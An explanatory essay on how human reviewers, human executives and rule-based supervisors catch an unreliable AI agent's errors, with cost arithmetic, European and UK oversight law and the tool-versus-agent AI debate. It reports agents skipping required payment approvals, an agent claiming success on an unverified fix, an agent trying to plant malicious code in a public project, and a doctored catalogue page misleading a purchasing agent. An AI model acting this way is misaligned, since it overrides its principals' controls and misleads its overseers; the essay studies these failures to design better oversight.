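# Human reviewers, human executives and rule-based supervisors for unreliable AI decisions: what they fix and what they cost

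## Three ways to supervise an unreliable model

A learned model is a computer system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Hospitals use such models to read scans, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and welfare offices to look for payment errors, and some cars use them to drive. An agent is a learned model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, sending email or making payments. Many of these systems decide well on average but occasionally decide very badly, and no training method yet eliminates the bad decisions. Organisations that want to use one anyway often leave the model unchanged and add a supervisor, which is anything that can approve, block, change or replace the model's decision before it takes effect. The supervisor may be a person who checks each decision, a person who makes the decision with the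 model as adviser, or a layer of written rules.

Suppose an accounts department has an AI agent that reads and pays 1,000 supplier invoices a day and gets 50 wrong. This set-up is realistic, since the agent catalogue in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes agents that capture invoices, validate them against purchase orders, look for duplicates and execute payments. The 5% error rate is also plausible. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 small purchasing tasks with simulated sellers. The best three (Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2) each completed 79 tasks, but across all 12 models, 175 of 960 runs (18%) failed. In about a third of the tasks the seller tried to trick the agent, so an ordinary accounts department should not expect a failure rate that high.

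### Why 95% right may not be good enough

Average accuracy counts every error the same. Suppose 49 of the day's 50 wrong payments are off by a few dollars and the fiftieth sends $400,000 to a fraudster. The agent is 95% accurate, just as it would be if the fiftieth error were also a few dollars.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. In simulated customer service, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Severe violations were rare, and the newest models committed the fewest violations overall. The researchers still kept safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the danger of a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They argue that an agent that succeeds on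 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working on its own.

Errors also repeat. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models on a task in which a simulated bank customer was due credits for returned goods, less processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, the models deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. An agent with a fault like this will probably make the same bad payment whenever a similar invoice comes in, so the 50 errors are unlikely to all be separate mistakes.

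The agent's stated confidence often fails to pick out the bad payments. If it did pick them out, the department could send only the doubtful ones to a person (an arrangement called deferral), and all this would matter less. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent paid a bill that carried the wrong date. It had noticed the error and tried to fix it but never checked that the fix had worked, and 86 steps later it reported complete success and gave the intended date as the real one. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate its chances of solving 87 research-level mathematics problems. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved 10%. Those problems are extremely hard, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found overconfidence greatest on hard tests and some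 underconfidence on easy ones. But models can be overconfident on more everyday work too. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight somewhat older models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, and found overconfidence in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a question-answering audit, OpenAI's model stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, though the confidence of Anthropic's model was close to its accuracy on the easier material.

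Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, has clearly improved in recent models. They found no consistent improvement in discrimination, the ability of confidence scores to separate successes from failures. The accounts department needs discrimination. A model that reports 95% confidence on every invoice and is right on 95% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the department find the 5% that are wrong.

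An accuracy figure also applies only to the cases it was measured on. Next month's invoices may come from a supplier in a new country, use a changed tax rate, or be photographed at an angle. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on older user requests with models trained on requests from the test period. The longer the gap, the more the requests had changed and the more often the older-trained model lost. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) makes the more general point that an average score on a fixed test does not directly predict how an agent will do on new cases, even if they resemble the test.

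### Who proposes, who decides, who can stop it

| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can stop the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer ("in the loop") | The model | The model, subject to a person's approval | The person, before it takes effect |
| Human executive | The model, as forecast, advice or plan | A person | The person, by not giving the order |
| Rule-based supervisor | The model | The model, within written limits | The rules, automatically |
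| Monitor ("on the loop") | The model | The model | A person who notices in time |

A human reviewer checks a decision the model has already made and approves or rejects it. In the accounts department, the agent fills in all 1,000 payments, and a clerk compares each one with its invoice before the money is sent. Fifty are wrong, but nothing on the screen shows which ones. The clerk will correct some of the 50 and also delay some correct payments.

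A human executive makes the decision and gives the order, while the model only predicts, advises or proposes plans. The agent no longer has access to the bank account. It still reads the invoices, matches them to orders and suggests what to pay, but the finance manager decides and releases the money. The agent's 50 errors are now bad suggestions, and whether they become bad payments depends on how much the manager relies on the agent's judgment. With 1,000 invoices in an eight-hour day, the manager has about 29 seconds for each. A manager who just signs the suggested list every afternoon is still only reviewing the agent's decisions.

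Writers use the terms for these roles loosely. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses "human-in-command" for a person with ultimate authority over a system, which sounds like an executive. Its example, however, is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a model's predictions about safety in a clinical trial, which is closer to review. The order of events is a better guide than the label, because a reviewer starts from a finished decision and looks for a reason to refuse it, whereas an executive has to arrive at a decision.

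A rule-based supervisor is a layer of explicit rules, either hand-written or formally derived, that blocks or replaces the model's output. For invoices, the rules might block a second payment against the same invoice number, block any amount above the purchase order, and hold payments to a bank account that changed in the past month. When a rule blocks a payment, a fallback takes over, which here is a queue where the invoice waits for a clerk. Duplicate payments and payments above the listed price were the main fault in 110 of the 175 failed runs that Chen and colleagues recorded. If the accounts department's errors had the same mix, the first two rules would target 31 of the 50, and the other 19 would go through unless another rule covered them. But the simulated sellers were trying to cause those two faults, so 31 is probably too high.

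Rules can do more than return a yes or a no. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope" in which the agent acts freely inside the rules, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. A related device, the interpretable decision layer, is a short, readable procedure, such as a scorecard, that turns the model's outputs into the final decision.

Under review, no payment goes out until the clerk approves it, whereas under "on the loop" monitoring, every payment goes out unless somebody watching a dashboard steps in. That person is a supervisor in the full sense only if there is time to act between a decision and its effect. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a purchasing agent that reads a doctored catalogue page and overpays one vendor by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review.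 Monitoring of that kind can prevent further bad orders but not the first forty, which is presumably why Kandikatla and Radeljić reserve the arrangement for low-risk systems.

Whichever kind of supervision is used, it must be able to stop an action without the model's cooperation. Bank-World required its agents to get approval through a queue before certain payments, but the agents could still pay without it. On nine tasks that Rupawalla audited, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol paid without prior approval a total of 31 times, while Grok 4.7 never did. An approval step that the agent can skip depends on the agent following instructions, which it does unreliably. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account, with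 permissions and checks that it cannot waive.

### Counting the errors

The same arithmetic applies to all three supervisors. Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its wrong decisions that the supervisor stops and corrects (the catch rate), and f the share of its right decisions that the supervisor stops or changes (the false-block rate).

A case can end badly in two ways. Either the model is wrong, with probability e, and the supervisor misses it, with probability 1 − c; or the model is right, with probability 1 − e, and the supervisor spoils it, with probability f. Adding the two gives

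error after supervision = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose 5% of 1,000 daily payments are wrong (e = 5%), and a clerk catches half of the wrong ones (c = 50%) but also stops 3% of the right ones (f = 3%). The clerk lets 25 of the 50 wrong payments through and stops 28.5 of the 950 right ones. That makes 53.5 wrong outcomes a day, compared with 50 without a clerk.

There are 19 right payments for every wrong one, so the clerk reduces the number of errors only if the catch rate is more than 19 times the false-block rate. This clerk's catch rate of 50% is less than 17 times the false-block rate of 3%. If the model erred 1% of the time, the catch rate would have to be more than 99 times the false-block rate. A supervisor who reduces errors with a poor model can therefore add errors with a good one.

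Published models of oversight often set f to zero in the formula above. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) gives the corrected success rate as the raw success rate plus the failure rate times the catch rate. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always right, which also sets c to 100%. The paper acknowledges that it makes this assumption for simplicity, but anyone who uses it in a budget will overestimate the reviewer's accuracy.

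The catch rate, c, depends on more than the person reviewing. Catching an error means both noticing it and correcting it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error-checking in the American food-aid programme, assumes that software has an 80% chance of flagging a detectable error and that a human reviewer has an 80% chance of correcting a real error once it is flagged, which makes the catch rate 64%. The catch rate also depends on the model under review. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checked matches from face recognition systems, and their success at spotting false matches fell by more than half when the system ran at its strictest setting. This is probably because a strict system lets through only the false matches that look most alike. If the same is true of other work, a better model leaves fewer errors for the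 clerk to find and makes each one harder to see.

### Weighing the errors by harm

Counting errors treats a wrong payment and a wrongly delayed one as equally bad, which they seldom are. A delayed supplier still gets paid later, but a fraudster does not return the money. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which includes a task of building an invoice screener, scores missed bad invoices separately because it treats them as the costly error.

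So let L1 be the loss from a wrong payment, L2 the loss from a wrongly stopped one, and k the cost of supervising one case. Without a supervisor the expected loss per invoice is e·L1. With one, it is e(1 − c)L1 + (1 − e)f·L2 + k. Supervision pays when the second sum is smaller than the first, and after cancelling the common terms that leaves

e·c·L1 > (1 − e)·f·L2 + k

The left side is the harm the supervisor prevents. On the right is the harm the supervisor does, plus the bill.

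If a wrong payment costs $200 and a wrongful stop costs $20, the same clerk prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 = $5.00 of loss per invoice and causes 0.95 × 0.03 × $20 = $0.57. Supervision is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than $4.43 per invoice, which pays for a little over six and a half minutes at a wage of $40 an hour. A three-minute check costs $2.00 and leaves the company $2,430 a day better off, even though the number of wrong outcomes rises. With k close to zero, a wrong payment would need to cost only 14% more than a wrongful stop for this clerk to be worthwhile.

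If the model errs only once in 80, the rate of the best three in the purchasing test, the same clerk prevents $1.25 of loss per invoice and causes $0.59. The difference pays for about a minute of checking, so the three-minute check now loses money. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reaches a similar threshold under different assumptions, namely that the worker chooses how long to check and never rejects good work. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten minutes, and a missed error leads to ten hours of lost time, checking takes more time than it saves once the model errs less than about 0.85% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a model is that good requires auditing 352 cases in a row without finding an error.

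Higher stakes, by contrast, raise the threshold. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how accurate a component of an AI team had to be for using it to break even. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which the team loses lives for mistakes, the required accuracy rose from 62% when the team had five lives to 85% when it had one. The accuracy a model needs to act alone therefore depends on L1.

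The values in this condition are hard to estimate. Darapaneni and colleagues built a similar model, which compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed, and they acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters. Their model also includes a term for errors that spread through later unreviewed actions. The condition above has no such term, so it probably understates the value of catching an error early when an agent repeats its mistakes.

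### A patch, and its price

Nowhere in this arithmetic does e change. The supervisor alters what happens to the model's errors and leaves their number alone, and in that sense it is a patch. Tomorrow the agent will get another 50 invoices wrong, and if the clerk is ill all 50 will go out. (A company can retrain the model on the clerk's corrections, but then the retraining lowers e, and the checking only supplied the data.)

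Correcting a model's errors can also hide how often it makes them. A director who counts wrong payments in the bank records finds 25 a day and may conclude that the agent errs 2.5% of the time. Azevedo calls this masking. In his example, a model is right 67% of the time and a corrector catches 70% of its errors, so 90% of the final work is correct and the model looks 35% more competent than it is. The danger is that somebody will use the 90% figure to argue that the corrector is no longer needed. Azevedo recommends recording accuracy both before and after correction, and using the accuracy before correction to decide how much authority to give the model.

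Supervision has four kinds of drawback. The most obvious is expense. Spending three minutes on each of 1,000 invoices takes 50 hours of work a day, or six full-time clerks. Rules cost little per case once they exist, though somebody has to write and maintain them. Supervision also delays every case, including the 950 that were already right. For invoices, this may mean missing an early-payment discount. Kandikatla and Radeljić point to medical emergencies, where waiting for a person to validate a decision can itself do harm. Supervision also blocks some good decisions, and here the clerk stops 28.5 payments a day that the agent got right.

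The fourth cost is the new failures that supervision introduces. Some come from people, such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Others come from the software used to control the model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined public records of agent teams that had failed at their tasks. In 26 of 58 runs from one set, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. They also note that when a recovery tool returns an agent to an earlier state after an error, the agent can repeat actions it has already carried out, including payments. An accounts department that installed such a tool to limit the damage from wrong payments could therefore pay some suppliers twice. Neither c nor f includes these failures,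 since both describe what a supervisor does with decisions the model has already made. A company that relies on the break-even condition has to add the expected loss from them to k.

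## The case for a human reviewer

Defenders of human review can accept that statistical models tend to forecast better than people. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) do so in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, but they still want a person in the process who is free to contradict the model. They argue that any model will make mistakes and that a person with other information can stop some of them. The case for human review also rests on needs that have little to do with accuracy, such as having someone to hear complaints and answer for the result.

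### What a reviewer can add

The accounts agent reads an invoice and a purchase order. A clerk may also know that the warehouse sent half the goods back yesterday and that nobody has entered the return yet. A more capable model would still get this payment wrong, because the missing fact isn't in anything it reads. Reviewers are most useful for errors like this, which they can still catch however good the model becomes. When the agent gets a hard judgment wrong and the clerk has the same evidence, the clerk will probably find it hard too.

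A clerk may also recognise that a case lies outside the model's experience. An agent may process the first invoice from a new country as confidently as any other, whereas a clerk who finds it odd can phone the supplier. This advantage depends on the kind of decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect people to notice when an image classifier labels a dog as a cat, but consider them less reliable at judging which students will succeed or which defendants will appear in court. A clerk can check whether a supplier has delivered the goods, but nobody can look up whether a borrower will repay. A reviewer who disagrees with a credit model can therefore only offer another forecast.

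A human reviewer can also handle objections. Suppose the agent rejects an invoice as a duplicate, and the supplier replies that it made two identical deliveries. A model might well handle that reply correctly, but the supplier would be appealing to the same system that rejected its invoice. A clerk can check the delivery notes and overturn the rejection.

A company can also hold a clerk accountable for a decision. After a fraudulent payment, it can ask the clerk how they checked it, and retrain or discipline a clerk who didn't. This accountability may also prevent errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias.

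### Child-welfare workers and the faulty scores

Field evidence on whether reviewers catch errors is rare because researchers can't ethically give false advice to officials who are making serious decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, a software fault gave officials false advice.

Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016 they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from county records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health. The model estimated each child's chances of being removed from the home and of being the subject of another call, and the screen showed the highest score in the family's case. If any child's removal score reached 18, the screen marked the investigation as "mandatory", but a worker could still close the case with a supervisor's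 approval.

The fault was in the live database queries, which returned zeros for some of the model's inputs. Most scores were right or nearly right, but a few were more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the original and corrected scores. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding cases in which workers had no choice.

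The workers used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. They investigated 58% of the cases that belonged in the mandatory group before it arrived and 71% afterwards, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. They closed 34% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and 43% of those it marked by mistake.

Workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that deserved a higher score and around 30% of the rest. Social workers' visits to the families support these choices. In this band, the county went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. The study has no such check on the calls that workers closed, so it can't show how many children in need they missed.

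Workers were more likely to accept scores that were too high, and clearly discounted them only in the top band. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study in which judges in Maryland leaned the other way. They discounted sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly too high, and were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Reviewers may be good at catching errors in only one direction, probably depending on which mistake they fear more.

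These figures look weaker when expressed as catch rates and false-block rates. For the mandatory marks, the catch rate was 43%, and the false-block rate must have been somewhat under 34%, since that figure averages over correct and mistaken marks. If most marks were correct, as the close match between displayed and recalculated scores suggests, the catch rate was perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 times the false-block rate, whereas the accounts clerk needed a ratio of 19. The comparison is unfair to the workers, though, because the score covers only part of what they have to weigh. A worker who closed a case with a correct high score may have been right to do so, given what the caller said. "Wrong" in this study means different from the properly calculated score, whether or not the displayed score was accurate about the child.

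Workers investigated about the same share of the cases that belonged in the mandatory group, whatever score the screen showed. De-Arteaga and colleagues infer that the workers recognised that the low scores were wrong. But if the displayed score made no difference to these cases, it is unclear why the share investigated rose by 13 points when the tool was introduced. The study can't settle this because it looked back at decisions already made and had no randomised comparison group.

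The model's inputs were wrong, and the workers could look up the correct values in a database, so they didn't have to forecast better than the model. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers can supply missing facts, but much weaker evidence that they can tell when a model weighs correct facts badly.

Human review has also stopped an AI agent. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The human maintainer refused the code after a warning from a student. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the student.

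### What European law requires, and why

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, connects this right with human dignity because it protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. This reason for having a human reviewer doesn't depend on how many errors the reviewer catches. An applicant whom an official hears and then refuses has been heard by a person, even if the refusal is as likely to be mistaken as one based on a score.

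The right has three exceptions, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. An organisation may fully automate a decision if the person expressly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

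Because Article 22 covers only "solely" automated decisions, an organisation can avoid it by adding a human reviewer, and might be tempted to add one who does very little. A version of this problem reached the EU's Court of Justice in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with credit scores. A lender had turned down a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

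The judges disagreed. In the judgment, CJEU (2023), they relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. They held that calculating a score is itself the automated decision when the score plays such a determining role. The court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes such scoring as prohibited in principle, though the German court must check whether national law contains a valid exception. The German court had also pointed out that if SCHUFA were right, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank would lack the information to explain it.

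After the SCHUFA ruling, a loan officer's signature does little to prove that a person made the decision if the officer nearly always follows the score. By the same reasoning, the Allegheny score looks more like advice, since workers closed a third of the cases it marked most strongly. The European Commission has since proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi, a digital-rights group, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise in the Council, which represents the member states, removed those changes.

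The EU's AI Act treats human oversight as a safety measure. Under Article 14, reproduced in its amended form on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A supervisor who catches nothing would fail that purpose, even if the procedure showed respect to the people affected. Companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state.

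These duties mostly concern design and don't require anyone to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person in a crowd by their face, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

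Article 14 also addresses automation bias, but it only requires suppliers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An employer might give its reviewers only half a minute per case, and the supplier doesn't control that.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The preamble attributes the extra burden on companies to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. A system already in use on the relevant date is generally exempt unless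 its design later changes significantly. If it is intended for use by public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### What makes a review meaningful

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so adding a token reviewer does not change its status. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions towards permission with safeguards. An organisation that fully automates a significant decision must tell the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

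The Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator, set out its reading of "meaningful" human involvement in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this guidance, the reviewer must assess the decision while it can still change and have the discretion and authority to alter it. The reviewer also needs training in the system's logic, limitations and risks, and must take into account the data behind the decision. These requirements apply to every decision about a person. Spot checks don't meet them, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Helping to design the system doesn't count either, because that happens long before anyone knows whom it will affect.

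The test for what counts as meaningful could still change. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and ministers can make regulations on what counts, with Parliament's approval. The Act sets a lower bar for the intelligence services. Their process need only include an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision, which would apparently be enough even if nobody used it.

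Ordinary employers seem to struggle most with giving reviewers enough time. When the ICO looked at automated recruitment, most employers told it that their tools only supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions in practice. Managers had many applications to get through and were unlikely to look at the low scorers. In one case study, a manager is trained to review every score but studies only the "green" candidates, then glances at the "red" ones and rejects them. The ICO treats those rejections as automated even though a person clicked the button. This kind of review can catch a bad candidate with a high score, but it will almost always miss a good candidate with a low one.

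Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the model. In Allegheny, workers heard the call themselves and could open the original records, which De-Arteaga and colleagues consider a key reason for the result. The tool didn't explain its scores. The researchers suggest that an explanation might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded workers they didn't need to check the records. The accounts clerk likewise needs access to the delivery notes and the supplier's file as well as the agent's summary of them, because the summary could be consistent and still be false.

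Keeping reviewers competent is harder than requiring them to be. The Allegheny workers had learned to screen calls before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who started afterwards would do as well. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes companies that let senior staff go and then hired them back as contractors to supervise the software that had replaced them. That can work while such people are available, but a department will eventually run out of them if its new staff never process invoices by hand.

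Reviewers need to be able to use their formal authority to refuse. In an opinion piece, McClune argues that the AI Act calls for a person who can override the system, while the systems penalise that person. The Allegheny workers overrode many mandatory marks even though each override required a supervisor's approval, so an extra step doesn't necessarily make refusal impossible. Regulatory guidance summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) already advised reviewers not to "routinely" apply the machine's recommendation.

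A high approval rate doesn't prove that the clerk is approving payments without reading them. If 5% of the agent's payments are wrong, a perfect clerk approves the other 95%, which is only slightly fewer than a clerk who approves everything unread. To tell the two apart, the company would have to plant invoices it knows are wrong and count how many the clerk stops.

### Before, during or after the action

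A reviewer has to check an irreversible action before it is taken. Under the UK guidance, human involvement counts only if it happens before the organisation applies the decision to the person. In the regulator's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. The accounts clerk's check works the same way and can prevent all of the harm.

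Review during the action, or "on the loop" monitoring, suits systems that work continuously or in many steps. Article 14's "stop" button is meant for this kind of review. The requirement that the system halt in a safe state matters as much as the button, because restarting a half-finished payment run carries the same risk of double payment as returning an agent to an earlier state.

Review after the action is essentially an appeal. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes "human involvement", which is part of making the decision, from "human intervention", which a person can request after a machine has decided. In another of the regulator's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits in real time, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges it. That costs far less than checking every case. UK law enforcement bodies can sometimes omit the usual safeguards,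 including telling the person, for instance to protect an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision themselves as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, so this later review doesn't depend on a complaint.

When review happens only on request, the reviewer sees an unrepresentative sample of cases. A supplier whose invoice the agent wrongly rejects will complain, and the company can pay it a week late. A supplier that is overpaid may keep quiet, and a fraudster certainly will. Review on request can therefore correct many wrongful refusals, but it does little about wrongful payments, which are the expensive mistakes in the accounts department.

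## The case for a human executive advised by the model

When a finance manager acts as executive, the agent only advises, and only the manager can send money. If the manager falls ill, no invoices are paid, whether legitimate or fraudulent.

Review before payment formally has the same default, but a clerk reviewing a payment looks for reasons to refuse it. The manager needs a reason to pay, so has to work out what the company owes, and may notice that half the delivery was returned. The arrangement also limits the damage a deceived agent can do. A doctored invoice may still lead the agent to give bad advice, but the agent can't act on that advice itself.

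The error formula still applies, with c as the share of bad suggestions that the manager replaces with the right decision and f as the share of good ones that the manager wrongly departs from. c should be higher than under review, because the manager thinks each case through. But f may rise too, since people who form their own view sometimes reject good advice, and each case costs more. Suppose the manager earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each invoice. If a wrong payment costs $200 and the agent errs 5% of the time, even a perfect manager saves only $10 per invoice, which just covers the cost of the manager's time. If a mistake would lose $50,000, a manager who catches only half the errors prevents $1,250 of expected loss per invoice. The arrangement therefore suits a small number of large decisions.

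### The tool AI debate

A well-known argument for confining AI to advice comes from a dispute about far more powerful systems. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied how to make advanced AI safe. His objection, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed advanced AI would act in the world by itself and neglected AI that works like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user, who can change the settings and ask again.

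Karnofsky described a "tool" and an "agent" as two-step programs. Both first calculate from existing data which action would most increase some measure P. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and the other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can keep the calculation and leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought most modern software allowed this. He also saw no reason to expect a tool to mislead its user, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise P.

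Only part of this holds for today's language models. A company can turn a payment agent into an adviser by taking away its bank password, without changing the underlying model. But the company doesn't get the clear view of the reasoning that Karnofsky expected. Nobody can list the actions the model considered and their scores, as a programmer can with a route planner. The model's explanation is more generated text, which may not match whatever led to the recommendation.

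Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to specify. A program that explains its plans needs a rule for choosing among explanations, and a sophisticated program would predict how the reader will respond to each one. Yudkowsky cited a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The advice succeeds by the program's measure because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

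He also doubted that people could check the best advice. A chess computer's reason for a move is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. If a program recommends a DNA sequence to produce a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted.

The worry about manipulation applies only if the program chooses its explanations for their effect on the reader. A route planner doesn't, because it draws every route in the same way. Language models come closer to Yudkowsky's case, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a persuasive answer can earn a high rating without being right. The worry about checking matters less for tasks where a person can test the conclusion without following the agent's reasoning. The finance manager, for example, can phone the warehouse to ask whether the goods arrived.

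Even a safe and honest adviser might lose out to systems that act. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives an economic reason based on Amdahl's law: the gain from speeding up part of a process is limited by the parts that stay slow. If a person accounts for half the time a trade takes, even an infinitely fast trading program can only double the overall speed. As the program gets faster, the person takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and the firm gains more by removing them.

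Gwern argues that the same can happen with mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later they mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, wins increasingly came from human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. In the error formula, e had become so small that almost any f was too large. But a chess program has the full position, whereas the accounts agent has no record of the return that nobody entered. The chess result is a good guide only for tasks where the model has all the relevant information.

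Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than advisers, because they can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any adviser, and sometimes better, because it can always limit itself to giving advice. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An accounts agent with access to the bank could match an adviser by never misusing that access, but the department's agent gets 50 payments a day wrong. Many of the actions that Gwern credits with making models smarter, such as concentrating on part of an input, happen inside the computer. A company can let its adviser search files and run calculations without letting it make payments.

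The economic argument is harder to answer. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to remain. Karnofsky had considered a version of this problem, in which developers race to build agents to gain power. He replied that anyone so reckless would probably ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This reply concedes a good deal, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, unless both are required to.

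### Separate planners and critics

Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes an "open agency" model for getting more from AI advisers without handing all the work to one of them. His earlier *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) criticised the habit of picturing very capable AI as a single rational agent. In an open agency, people set a goal, several generative models propose different plans, and other models criticise and compare them. People then choose a plan, and separate agents carry it out in small steps with fixed budgets and deadlines, while independent monitors check the results and prompt revisions.

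Suppose a company needs a new supplier. Three models each draft a contract, and other models check the drafts for hidden costs or signs of fraud. The manager picks a contract, and an agent places a trial order for no more than $5,000. The manager decides on the plan and leaves the individual steps to the agent, much as a programmer may approve a coding agent's whole plan before it starts work.

Drexler recommends this arrangement for long projects that combine many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Human organisations already tend to divide planning, execution and auditing in such projects, so the extra structure is less of a burden than it would be in driving a car. Driving and board games need fast decisions, and a single agent may handle them efficiently and safely.

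The arrangement's safety depends heavily on the critics making different mistakes. If three critics each miss 20% of bad plans and their errors are independent, only 0.8% of bad plans get past all three. If they all miss the same plans, 20% still get through. Models trained on similar data probably fall somewhere between, so buying three copies of one product adds little.

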